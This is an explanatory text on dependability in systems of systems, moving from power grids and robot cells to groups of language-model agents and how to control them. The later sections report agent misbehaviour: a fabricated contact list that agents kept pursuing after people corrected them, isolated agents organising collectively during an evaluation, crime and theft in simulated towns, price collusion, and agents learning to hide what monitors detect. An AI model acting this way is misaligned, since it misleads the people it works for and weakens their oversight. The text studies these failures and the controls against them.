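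No system is perfect on any of these attributes, so Avizienis and colleagues also define a dependable system as one whose failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

They also distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the AWS outage, the fault was a design that let an Enactor act on an outdated check. This fault lay dormant until one Enactor was unusually slow. The error was the old plan in force and then the empty address record, and the failure was that customers couldn't reach the database. This failure was in turn a fault for the software that manages AWS's servers, whose leases then expired. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because a program overwrites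 the wrong value before anything uses it.

### Failures without a faulty part

In the retry example, the server and the programs all met their specifications once the pause was over, yet every answer came too late.

In the standard account of dependability, by Avizienis and colleagues, whether a service has failed depends on what the system is for. A service can therefore comply with its written specification and still fail, in which case the specification is at fault. They add that people may recognise such a failure only by its consequences, and may disagree about whether it is one. Drivers who pay more for petrol because pricing programs have learned not to compete would call that a failure, while the station owners might not.

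But calling it a specification fault doesn't help anyone find it in advance. A system of systems may have no specification for the whole, and the fault may lie in how two rules combine, like the Spanish voltage limits for the grid and for the power plants. Either limit could be reasonable if the other were different. Conventional safety analysis often starts by listing the ways each part can fail. An engineer who did this for the server and the programs would miss the overload, because it continues when none of them has failed.

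The remedy is to write requirements for the combination, such as a minimum gap between the highest permitted voltage and the lowest disconnection threshold. Someone then has to be responsible for that requirement, and in a system of systems it is often unclear who that is.

### When copies fail together

The usual protection against a failing part is a second one. If two units each fail 1 percent of the time, and independently, both fail together 0.01 percent of the time. Now suppose that 10 percent of each unit's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. If p is the failure probability of one unit, β the share of failures with a common cause and n the number of units, the chance that all fail together is about

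β·p + [(1 − β)·p]ⁿ

| Units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The common cause makes a pair about eleven times as likely to fail. Adding a third unit then improves reliability very little, because it does not change the probability of a common-cause failure.

Shared software is an especially strong common cause. A programming mistake is in every copy from the start and the same input triggers it everywhere, whereas two bearings wear out at different times, so β is close to 1 for such a fault. Identical copies help with mistakes that only show up under rare timing, because a second attempt seldom meets the same conditions. For other programming mistakes, Avizienis and colleagues recommend design diversity, in which separate teams write separate programs for the same function.

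Using diverse versions of a program helps less than one might hope, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently from one specification. Out of a million test inputs, 1,255 made at least two programs fail, far more than if the programs had failed independently.

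Redundancy can also be lost without anyone noticing. If a second unit takes over without a signal, users notice nothing and the operator may not learn that only one unit is left. A system that masks faults therefore also needs to report them.

### Restoring an invariant

Engineers can't list in advance every arrangement of a system that reorganises itself, but they can state an invariant and let the system choose any arrangement that satisfies it. Researchers in Augsburg developed this idea as the restore-invariant approach.

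Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Systems with Self-x Properties*, apply it to a model of a factory cell. Three robots each have the tools to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Changing tools takes time, so each robot normally does one task, and carts carry the workpieces between them. The invariant is that the cell can process a workpiece in the right order, which requires a robot with a working tool for every task and carts that connect the robots in sequence. When the drill breaks on the robot that is drilling, the cell goes through these steps:

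1. It detects that the invariant no longer holds and interrupts production.
2. It searches for a new arrangement. Here the two outer robots swap tasks, while the middle one goes on inserting screws. The workpieces also have to travel in the opposite direction, or the cell would tighten screws before drilling the holes.
3. A small program called a result checker compares the proposed arrangement with the invariant. If the proposal violates the invariant, the checker blocks it and the search continues.
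4. The robots and carts adopt the new arrangement and resume work.

The result checker comes from a later version of the approach, which Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011) describe in *Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour*. Only this short checker needs a proof, so the search can use a learning program or an evolutionary algorithm that nobody can verify.

Güdemann and colleagues used software that explores every state of their model to prove that, as long as a valid arrangement exists, every workpiece eventually gets all three treatments, and never in the wrong order. The proof assumes that the cell detects broken tools and that the search finds a valid arrangement whenever there is one. The checker alone doesn't ensure the second assumption, because it can only reject bad proposals.

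Such a cell has nine tools, so there are 512 combinations of working and broken tools, and 247 of them still allow one task per robot. Production can continue after any two tools break. If three break, it has to stop only if all three belong to the same robot or do the same task, which is true of 6 of the 84 possible combinations.

The version by Nafz and colleagues works without a central controller. A robot that loses a tool asks its neighbours to join a temporary group, which grows until its members can do all the tasks they had before. They then redistribute those tasks while the rest of the factory keeps working. Nafz and colleagues state that one can prove that a local repair restores the invariant for the whole system, provided that nothing fails elsewhere.

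### What the guarantee leaves open

Nafz and colleagues describe the allowed states as a corridor that the system tries to stay in. If INV is the invariant and Θ means that no valid arrangement is possible, the reorganisation has to satisfy

always: if not INV, then eventually (INV or Θ)

The formula specifies which states the system must return to, but not how soon or what may happen in the meantime. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a power grid that collapsed and recovered a day later would satisfy the formula. A rule that no robot may move while a person is inside the fence must also hold during the reorganisation, so it needs its own invariant.

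An invariant doesn't ensure progress either. Sifakis points out that a system needs both goals that it must respect at all times and goals that it completes and sets aside. A cell that stands still forever never drills in the wrong order, but it never finishes a workpiece, so Güdemann and colleagues also had to prove that workpieces get finished.

The definition of Θ determines what happens when no valid arrangement exists. If Θ only means that the search found nothing, a program that always gives up would satisfy the formula. If Θ can never be true, the formula requires a successful repair even after all three drills have broken. A useful definition falls between these two, such as Θ meaning that too few working tools remain.

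The cell then needs a fallback that its designers have chosen in advance. Güdemann and colleagues suggest that one robot could do two tasks, which is slower, or that the cell could drill and insert screws without tightening them. If robots may take on several tasks, the cell needs only one working tool of each kind, which raises the number of good enough combinations from 247 to 343 out of 512. In the remaining 169, it can deliver partly finished workpieces or stop and call a technician.

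The approach suits a factory because one owner can reassign the robots. A road authority can't swap drivers' journeys, and no regulator sets prices at petrol stations. In such systems an observer can still check whether an invariant holds, but restoring it requires one of the weaker interventions described earlier, such as sanctions or an emergency stop.

### Certificates that machines exchange

A farmer who hitches a baler from one manufacturer to a tractor from another may create a system that neither manufacturer has assessed as a whole. Schneider and Trapp use this example in *B-space* because a baler can control the tractor's steering and acceleration through a common communication standard. Engineers currently examine specific pairs of machines, so 50 tractor models and 200 implements would require 10,000 examinations.

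Under their alternative, each machine carries a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. Its manufacturer writes the certificate during development. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide to the method, a certificate contains guarantees that the machine can give, demands that it makes on other machines, and evidence that it has to collect while running. Simple and/or logic connects them. An invented pair of certificates might look like this:

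| | Tractor | Baler |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | starts braking within 0.8 seconds if the baler's signal stops | can safely control the tractor at up to 15 km/h |
| Demand | none | the tractor starts braking within 1 second if the signal stops |
| Evidence | the brakes have passed their self-test | the baler's door is closed |

When the farmer connects the machines, software compares the baler's demand with the tractor's guarantee. Both concern the same kind of service, and the tractor's 0.8 seconds is within the baler's limit of 1 second, so the machines are compatible. A tractor that needed 1.5 seconds would fail the check, and the baler would not get control.

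A second check runs throughout operation. If the door opens, the baler loses the evidence for its guarantee, so the guarantee lapses and the driver has to take over. The monitoring software can go by the majority of its latest readings so that one faulty reading doesn't interrupt the work, but this delays the response. With three readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, the guarantee may lapse up to 0.2 seconds after the door opens, and in that time a tractor at 15 km/h travels another 0.8 metres.

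The 50 tractors and 200 implements need only 250 certificates. They also need a common vocabulary, so that "starts braking" means the same to every manufacturer. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to define it. Schneider and Trapp think this is feasible in an industry such as farming, where engineers know in general how machines will interact, but hardly possible when machines from unrelated industries meet without shared rules. The farmer can also park the tractor during the first check and confirm some points by hand, whereas cars coordinating at a crossroads would have to complete the check while moving.

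Certificates have two limits that matter for emergent behaviour. The first check arranges the machines in a graph without loops, and a machine can join only if machines already in the graph provide the guarantees it needs. Two machines that each need a guarantee from the other therefore can't both join, even though mutual influence produces most emergent effects. A system can also be unsafe even when every pair of machines in it is compatible. A server and each program that uses it could exchange matching certificates, and the retry overload would still occur unless someone had included a limit on the total load.

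Guarantees may also lapse for many machines at once. If 1,000 cars rely on the same traffic data and lose it, all 1,000 switch to their fallback in the same second. If the certificates specify stopping as the fallback, the cars all stop together and block the city's roads. The fallbacks therefore need the same analysis as the German solar plants that were all set to switch off at 50.2 Hz.

### The case against certifying in advance

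Engineers usually justify trust in a dangerous system with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, supported by evidence such as tests and analyses. An independent body may then certify the system. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) notes that the traditional approach requires the software, its surroundings and all the evidence to be in their final form. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) had already identified this as a problem for aircraft with modular electronics, whose configuration can change throughout their life.

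A system of systems rarely has a final form, and under the conventional process every modification can require a new certificate. Schneider and Trapp add that no central integrator is responsible for the result. Much of the evidence also becomes available only in operation, and the test hours required for rare failures are not feasible. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* concludes that a final safety case is virtually impossible during development.

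Defenders of conventional assurance can reply that the problem is letting a safety-critical system change so freely. An operator can restrict who may join, fix the rules of interaction and hold back updates until someone has assessed them. These limits remove some of the flexibility that made the system attractive, but aviation shows that people accept such limits when lives are at stake.

Another response is to keep the safety case but divide it up. Kelly proposes building it from modules, so that a change in one part does not require reviewing the whole argument. Conditional certificates also leave some conditions for the machines to check. Schneider and Trapp want to leave the machines as little of this work as possible, since constructing a sound safety argument takes creativity and experience. An operator can also expand in steps and treat each step as a new claim that needs evidence.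 Waymo's confirmation requests were adequate for a small fleet, but reviewing them each time the fleet doubled would have given the company several chances to recalculate its staff's workload.

None of these replies settles the matter. Adler and colleagues judge that the new safety methods help but would not be enough even if engineers combined them all. This admission is notable because their own institute, Fraunhofer IESE, developed conditional certificates. Much of the criticism of conventional assurance also comes from the institute, including *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), which describes safety assurance as a particularly important challenge for cooperative machines. Rushby and Kelly worked elsewhere, so the criticism has wider support than the proposed solution. Schneider and Trapp report that certification bodies have accepted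 their certificates in industrial projects, but they are assessing their own method.

### Who answers for the whole

EU machinery law makes one company responsible for a group of machines if the group counts as a single product. The Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies, and the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace it on 20 January 2027. Under both, machines arranged and controlled to function as an integral whole count as one machine, and whoever assembles them is its manufacturer. This is usually a specialised integrator, but it is the factory if it assembles the machines for its own use. The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the whole, including those that arise between the machines, declare that it meets the legal requirements and attach the CE mark. One company is therefore clearly responsible for the joint behaviour of the robot cell, even if every robot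 comes from a different supplier with its own declaration.

The baler falls under a different rule because it is interchangeable equipment, which a user attaches to change what a machine or tractor does. The farmer doesn't become a manufacturer by hitching it up. According to the European Commission's guide to the directive, the baler's manufacturer must ensure that the combination is safe and state in the instructions which tractors are suitable, by model or technical characteristics. A conditional certificate would be a version of this list that the machines can check.

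Under the new regulation, anyone who later makes a "substantial modification", whether physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the system it affects. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. A reorganisation that the manufacturer designed the cell to perform would not normally qualify, so the manufacturer remains responsible for the arrangements the cell selects. The regulation also requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from behaviour that the manufacturer intends to evolve after the sale. Employers have a separate duty under EU law to keep the equipment their workers use safe.

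These rules don't cover groups of machines without common control. According to the Commission's guide, machines form an integral whole only if they serve a common function, directly affect one another's operation and share a control system. Suppose harvesters that belong to five farmers coordinate by radio which fields each one works, and two of them together block an emergency exit that neither would have blocked alone. Each manufacturer answers for its harvester and each employer for its workers, but the fleet as a whole has no manufacturer to answer for it. Power grids, cloud services and pricing programs aren't machinery, so other laws apply to them.

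Compensation follows separate rules. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. But the claim still depends on a defective product, and the fleet's defect may lie only in how the harvesters work together. The five farmers would have to cover that case by contract before they connect the machines, naming one operator for the fleet with the authority to refuse a harvester and to stop them all.

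## Groups of AI agents

Nobody can list in advance everything that agents built on language models might send one another, as the five farmers could for their harvesters. Such an agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool such as a web browser, observe the result and repeat. Agents communicate in ordinary language, so a message can contain anything that can be put into words. They can also take up new tools and roles while they run, and many of them share one underlying model.

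AI agents can pass false information to one another, whereas relays in a power plant affect each other only through the voltage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, one agent mentioned a contact list of 93 people that it had made up. Another agent, asked to look for the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and from then on agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

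In a more serious case, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had organised collectively during an evaluation at OpenAI in July.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

A common way to make agents more reliable is to let several of them answer and take the majority answer. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. If two models each picked at random among three wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time.

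Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a cause that misleads all five, the majority is wrong 11 percent of the time. If all their errors coincide, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, which is no better than a single agent. The same common-cause problem limits redundant hardware, and copies of one model are an extreme case of it.

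Agents also copy one another. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and this can also make an agent give up a correct answer when its peers disagree. In one study Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive adversary in a debate between agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Hiding the other answers until every agent has committed to its own prevents this copying, but it does not correct errors the agents already share.

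### The naming game

Copying can also produce order that nobody planned. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), with a game that researchers had previously used to study how people settle on shared words:

1. The program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each chooses a name, such as a letter, from the same list, without seeing the other's choice.
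3. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't.
4. Each agent remembers only its own last few rounds, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

The main experiments used groups of 24 agents and a list of ten names. Other experiments used groups of up to 200 agents. The whole group came to use a single name with each of four models, three from Meta and one from Anthropic.

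The groups also had biases that the researchers couldn't find in single agents. Even when agents without any history chose about equally between two names, groups settled on one far more often than the other. Testing each agent before the game would have missed this, because the preference appeared only after agents began reacting to earlier rounds.

In the last experiment, the researchers added committed agents that always used a rival name. Above a certain share of the group, these agents overturned the established convention. That share ranged from about 2 percent to about 67 percent, depending heavily on the model and on which name the group was already using.

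A simple invented rule shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose each agent uses whichever of two names at least two of its last three partners used. If a share x of a large group uses a name now, the share in the next round is

3x² − 2x³

A name that starts with 52 percent of the group has more than 99 percent after ten rounds. Now let a share c of the group be committed to the rival name, which nobody else uses at first. If y is the rival name's total share, its next value is

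c + (1 − c)·(3y² − 2y³)

The rival name stops spreading if its share reaches a value that the next step leaves unchanged. Setting the next value equal to y gives c = u/(1 + u), where u = y − 2y². The largest possible u is 1/8, so no such value exists when c is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With 10 percent committed agents, only about 7 percent of the others use the rival name at any time. With 12 percent, everyone eventually switches. If agents instead follow the majority of their last five partners, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. An operator therefore can't apply a safe limit from one model to another that responds differently to its history.

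Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg criticised the experiment in *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025). They showed that the models could recognise the game, which is widely published, and argued that the agents may have been reproducing its known outcome. Ashery and colleagues replied that the results differed between models in ways that simple recall would not explain. The dispute matters less for control than for using such experiments to study human societies, because a group that converges on a bad convention is a problem whether or not the models' training data described conventions.

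Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, object that the study had only two competing conventions and nearly identical agents. The objection about two conventions applies more to the experiment with committed minorities than to the one with ten names. The objection about identical agents is harder to answer, because agents that work for different people would have different goals, and some might gain from refusing to conform.

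The closest independent evidence comes from a different set-up, in which Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia let agents see every other agent's current choice between two options and revise their own. Groups again reached agreement without being told to, but only up to a critical size, which was larger for more capable models. More capable models may therefore make large-scale conventions more likely.

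### Five simulated towns

Agents in the naming game could only choose a name. *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a much less restricted experiment by Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses. The company ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents had the same roles in every town, such as scientist or mediator. They needed energy to survive and had to act to earn it. Each town's rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents could change the rules if 70 percent approved. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

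| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | all ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | crimes still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | all agents dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | all agents dead within seven days |
| all four models | 352 | seven agents died, then crimes levelled off |

The agents that used Claude committed no crimes in a town of their own, but some of them turned to intimidation and theft in a town they shared with agents that used other models. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the agents' ecosystem, not a fixed property of the model.

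This observation is interesting but weak evidence. The company ran each set-up "several times" without saying how many, and the published figures come from one run of each. It reports that the numbers varied between runs while the general pattern stayed the same, and it makes no causal claims about the models. Claude's agents may have copied the others' behaviour, but they may also have responded to attacks or to an energy shortage that their own town never had.

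Deepak Akkil, who created the towns, told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. Agents in the same place at the same time also face the same conditions, which could produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to make randomly chosen agents commit an act and compare what happens around them with what happens elsewhere.

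Press figures do not fully match the company's. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gives 180 crimes for Grok's town in the headline, while the company counts 183. Verdict lists 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts for Gemini's town, which leaves 65 of the company's 683 crimes unexplained.

The peaceful town also had a weakness, which Emergence AI calls a rubber-stamp dynamic. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. When all ten voters run on the same model, requiring 70 percent approval offers little protection, because an argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest.

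The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no safeguards within the models can keep such systems predictable, and he recommends a separate safety layer based on formal verification. His company would benefit if businesses accepted this, and the experiment didn't test such a layer. The experiment does suggest a simpler safeguard, which is to remove tools for prohibited actions. The towns' rules banned arson, but agents still had a tool for committing it. Removing that tool would have prevented arson whatever the agents learned from one another.

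### When one organisation owns all the agents

What an operator can remove or enforce depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute therefore sort controls by setting in their framework for the Australian government. An organisation that owns every agent can apply all of the following controls itself.

One study that Reid and colleagues cite attributes about a third of failures in groups of agents to poor coordination. One way to reduce such failures is to make agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In one of the framework's examples, an employee asks for a flight to a conference. A chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. With a form, the fields for the departure airport and the class of travel would be empty, so the booking agent would stop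 and ask. An agent can still fill in a field wrongly, so someone also has to compare the final result with the original request.

An agent that isn't allowed to make a payment may ask one that is, and the second agent may mistake the request for an order from its owner. To prevent this, the framework checks the owner's authority at every sensitive action and gives helpers narrower permissions than the agent that created them. If the owner shuts down a supervising agent, its helpers have to stop too. Each helper also has a time limit, so it stops even if the shutdown signal doesn't reach it.

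People who supervise many agents can't read everything the agents write. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the work that reviewers check. If the reviewers find only 12 of 20, they are probably missing many real errors too. If developers train agents to score well with a monitor, the agents may learn to hide what it is meant to detect, so the framework advises keeping the monitor's scores out of training.

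*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) proposes adding a monitor for the whole group that can override individual agents, along with backup agents and a way to return to an earlier safe state. It presents these as research problems and reports no experiments. Backup agents would help less if they ran on the same model as the agents they replaced, because they could fail in the same way.

### Several organisations on one platform

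On a shared platform, no company can inspect another's agents, so control depends on what the companies agree to and what the platform can enforce. Reid and colleagues recommend that the companies agree on the meanings of important terms, since "delivered" may mean handed to a courier in one company and signed for by the customer in another. They also propose joint tests, records that each company signs so that it can't change them later, and a waiting period in which a person can cancel a large transaction.

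Preventing some failures requires limits that apply to every agent. In the GovSim simulations, most groups of language models that shared a fishery or pasture quickly used it up, although they could have sustained it. Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 fish that doubles every month but can't exceed 100. If each catches 10 a month, the stock recovers fully every time. If each catches 12, it recovers only to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, which is too little for a third catch of 60. An agent that holds back alone leaves more for the others to catch, so the platform has to set the quota.

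Collusion like that in the pricing experiments is different, because the owners gain from it and have little reason to report it. The framework therefore has the platform look for prices that move together. Common costs also make prices move together, so a match should be treated as a reason to investigate, not as proof of collusion. Lee and colleagues cite simulated markets in which strict enforcement was necessary to curb collusion between agents, but many such experiments have only two sellers and fixed rules of interaction.

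Some of the framework's proposals need more work. Reid and colleagues propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, to prevent thousands of shopping agents from switching supplier at once. A fixed delay would give the supplier time to react, but if the agents all responded to the same price cut and waited an hour, they would still switch together. Random delays would spread the switches out, as they do when many programs reconnect to a server.

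The framework also advises keeping secret the trigger of an emergency stop for shared resources, so that agents can't exploit it. A secret trigger might avoid the rush that published circuit breakers can cause, but it makes complaints harder, because a company whose agents were halted can't check whether the platform applied its own rule. Agents may also work out the trigger after a few halts.

### Open environments where nobody sees the whole

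On the open internet, an agent may deal with another agent whose owner, purpose and instructions are unknown. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such agent as a possible adversary, and whatever it sends as information rather than instructions. An organisation can also cap how much its own agents spend and how often they act. These measures limit the organisation's losses but give it no control over what the population of agents does.

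Controlling the population would require several things that don't exist yet, the first being a way to tell how many separate parties are present. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 90 agents each. A reputation system that counts every agent's opinion would give 90 votes to someone with 90 agents. Technical standards for linking an agent to its owner are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials.

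An emergency stop would be even harder to arrange. A stock exchange can halt its own market, but many operators would have to stop their agents together to contain a failure that spreads through shared tools and websites, and it is unclear who could legally order this. Monitoring has the same problem, because the control charts described earlier need answers from every agent at regular intervals and nobody is in a position to collect them.

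### Designing markets and platforms for agents

One could design the places where agents meet instead of adding controls afterwards. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how separate an economy of AI agents should be from the human one. They expect the two to become closely connected unless someone deliberately designs them otherwise, so a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. A more separate market could contain the damage but would also be less useful.

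One of their proposals is to give every user's agent the same starting budget in a special currency and to allocate scarce resources by auction. Like karma on the roads, this would stop rich users from using their money to outbid everyone else. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals. If one agent bargains the price of an hour of computing down to 8 credits while another pays 10, the first can buy 12.5 hours with a budget of 100 credits and the second only 10. If the extra computing makes the first agent more capable, its lead grows. Bargaining skill would matter less in an auction where all buyers pay the same price.

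Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "mission economies", markets that reward agents for contributing to a collective goal. Someone would have to measure the contributions, and agents could learn to raise their measured contributions without advancing the goal.

Lee and colleagues want test platforms on which researchers can vary one property at a time, such as how often the platform audits agents or how many actions it permits. They call a group of agents a society only if its members have their own objectives, share enforced rules, decide for themselves and interact in large numbers over time. They think no existing system fully meets all four conditions. Group size matters for testing because a rule that works in a small group can fail in a large one, for instance when agents learn to flood a channel on which they are supposed to take turns.

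They also suggest remedies for particular failures. For example, in a prediction market, where agents bet on future events, late bettors may copy early ones, so the platform could delay publishing the total bets. Suppose 101 agents each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If everyone copies the first agent, the market is right only 60 percent of the time. The delay would prevent copying, but it would not help if all 101 agents run on one model and make the same mistakes. The market would then be no better than a single agent.

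Most of these controls have had little or no testing with groups of agents:

| Control | Who has to act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A dissenting agent in group discussions | the owner | reduced conformity in experiments |
| Rephrasing messages between agents | the owner | blocked many hidden signals in tests, but not all |
| Different models within a group | the owner | plausible, but the false contact list spread through a mixed group |
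| Strict enforcement against collusion | the platform | curbed it in small simulated markets |
| Emergency stops for agent markets | the platform | mixed results in stock markets, proposed for agents |
| Delayed publication of bets | the platform | proposed |
| Equal budgets and mission economies | whoever designs the market | proposed |
| Credentials that link agents to owners | an issuer that doesn't exist yet | standards exist, but no general system |

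### The case for concentrating on single models

Some people would focus mainly on making each model safer. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach to the most advanced general-purpose models, relying mainly on evaluating and testing each one. There are good reasons for this approach. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another, and that customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time.

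Many group failures also begin with one agent's mistake. In a study by Barrak that the framework cites, agents worked in sequence as planner, executor and critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A better planner would have prevented more of these failures than better communication between the agents.

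The simulated towns can also support this view. The four single-model towns had identical rules and roles, but one recorded no crimes and another recorded 683. Picking the right model would apparently help more than any rule change the company reports.

An essay in Social Europe argues the opposite, comparing the EU's approach to that of financial regulators who examined banks one at a time and missed the risks between them. The naming game is better evidence for the essay's position than the towns are, because the model stayed the same in the game and the bias appeared only when agents interacted. But the agents were playing only for points, and nobody has shown how often such biases cause harm in practice.

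The two views differ on what would happen if every model became more reliable. Barrak's chain of agents would fail less often. Pricing agents might collude more successfully, since a capable seller would aim for high prices, and better models reached agreement in larger groups in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. Testing models one at a time is much cheaper than testing the group, which is a reason to do it first, but it can't replace testing the group when the agents compete, copy one another or share a resource.
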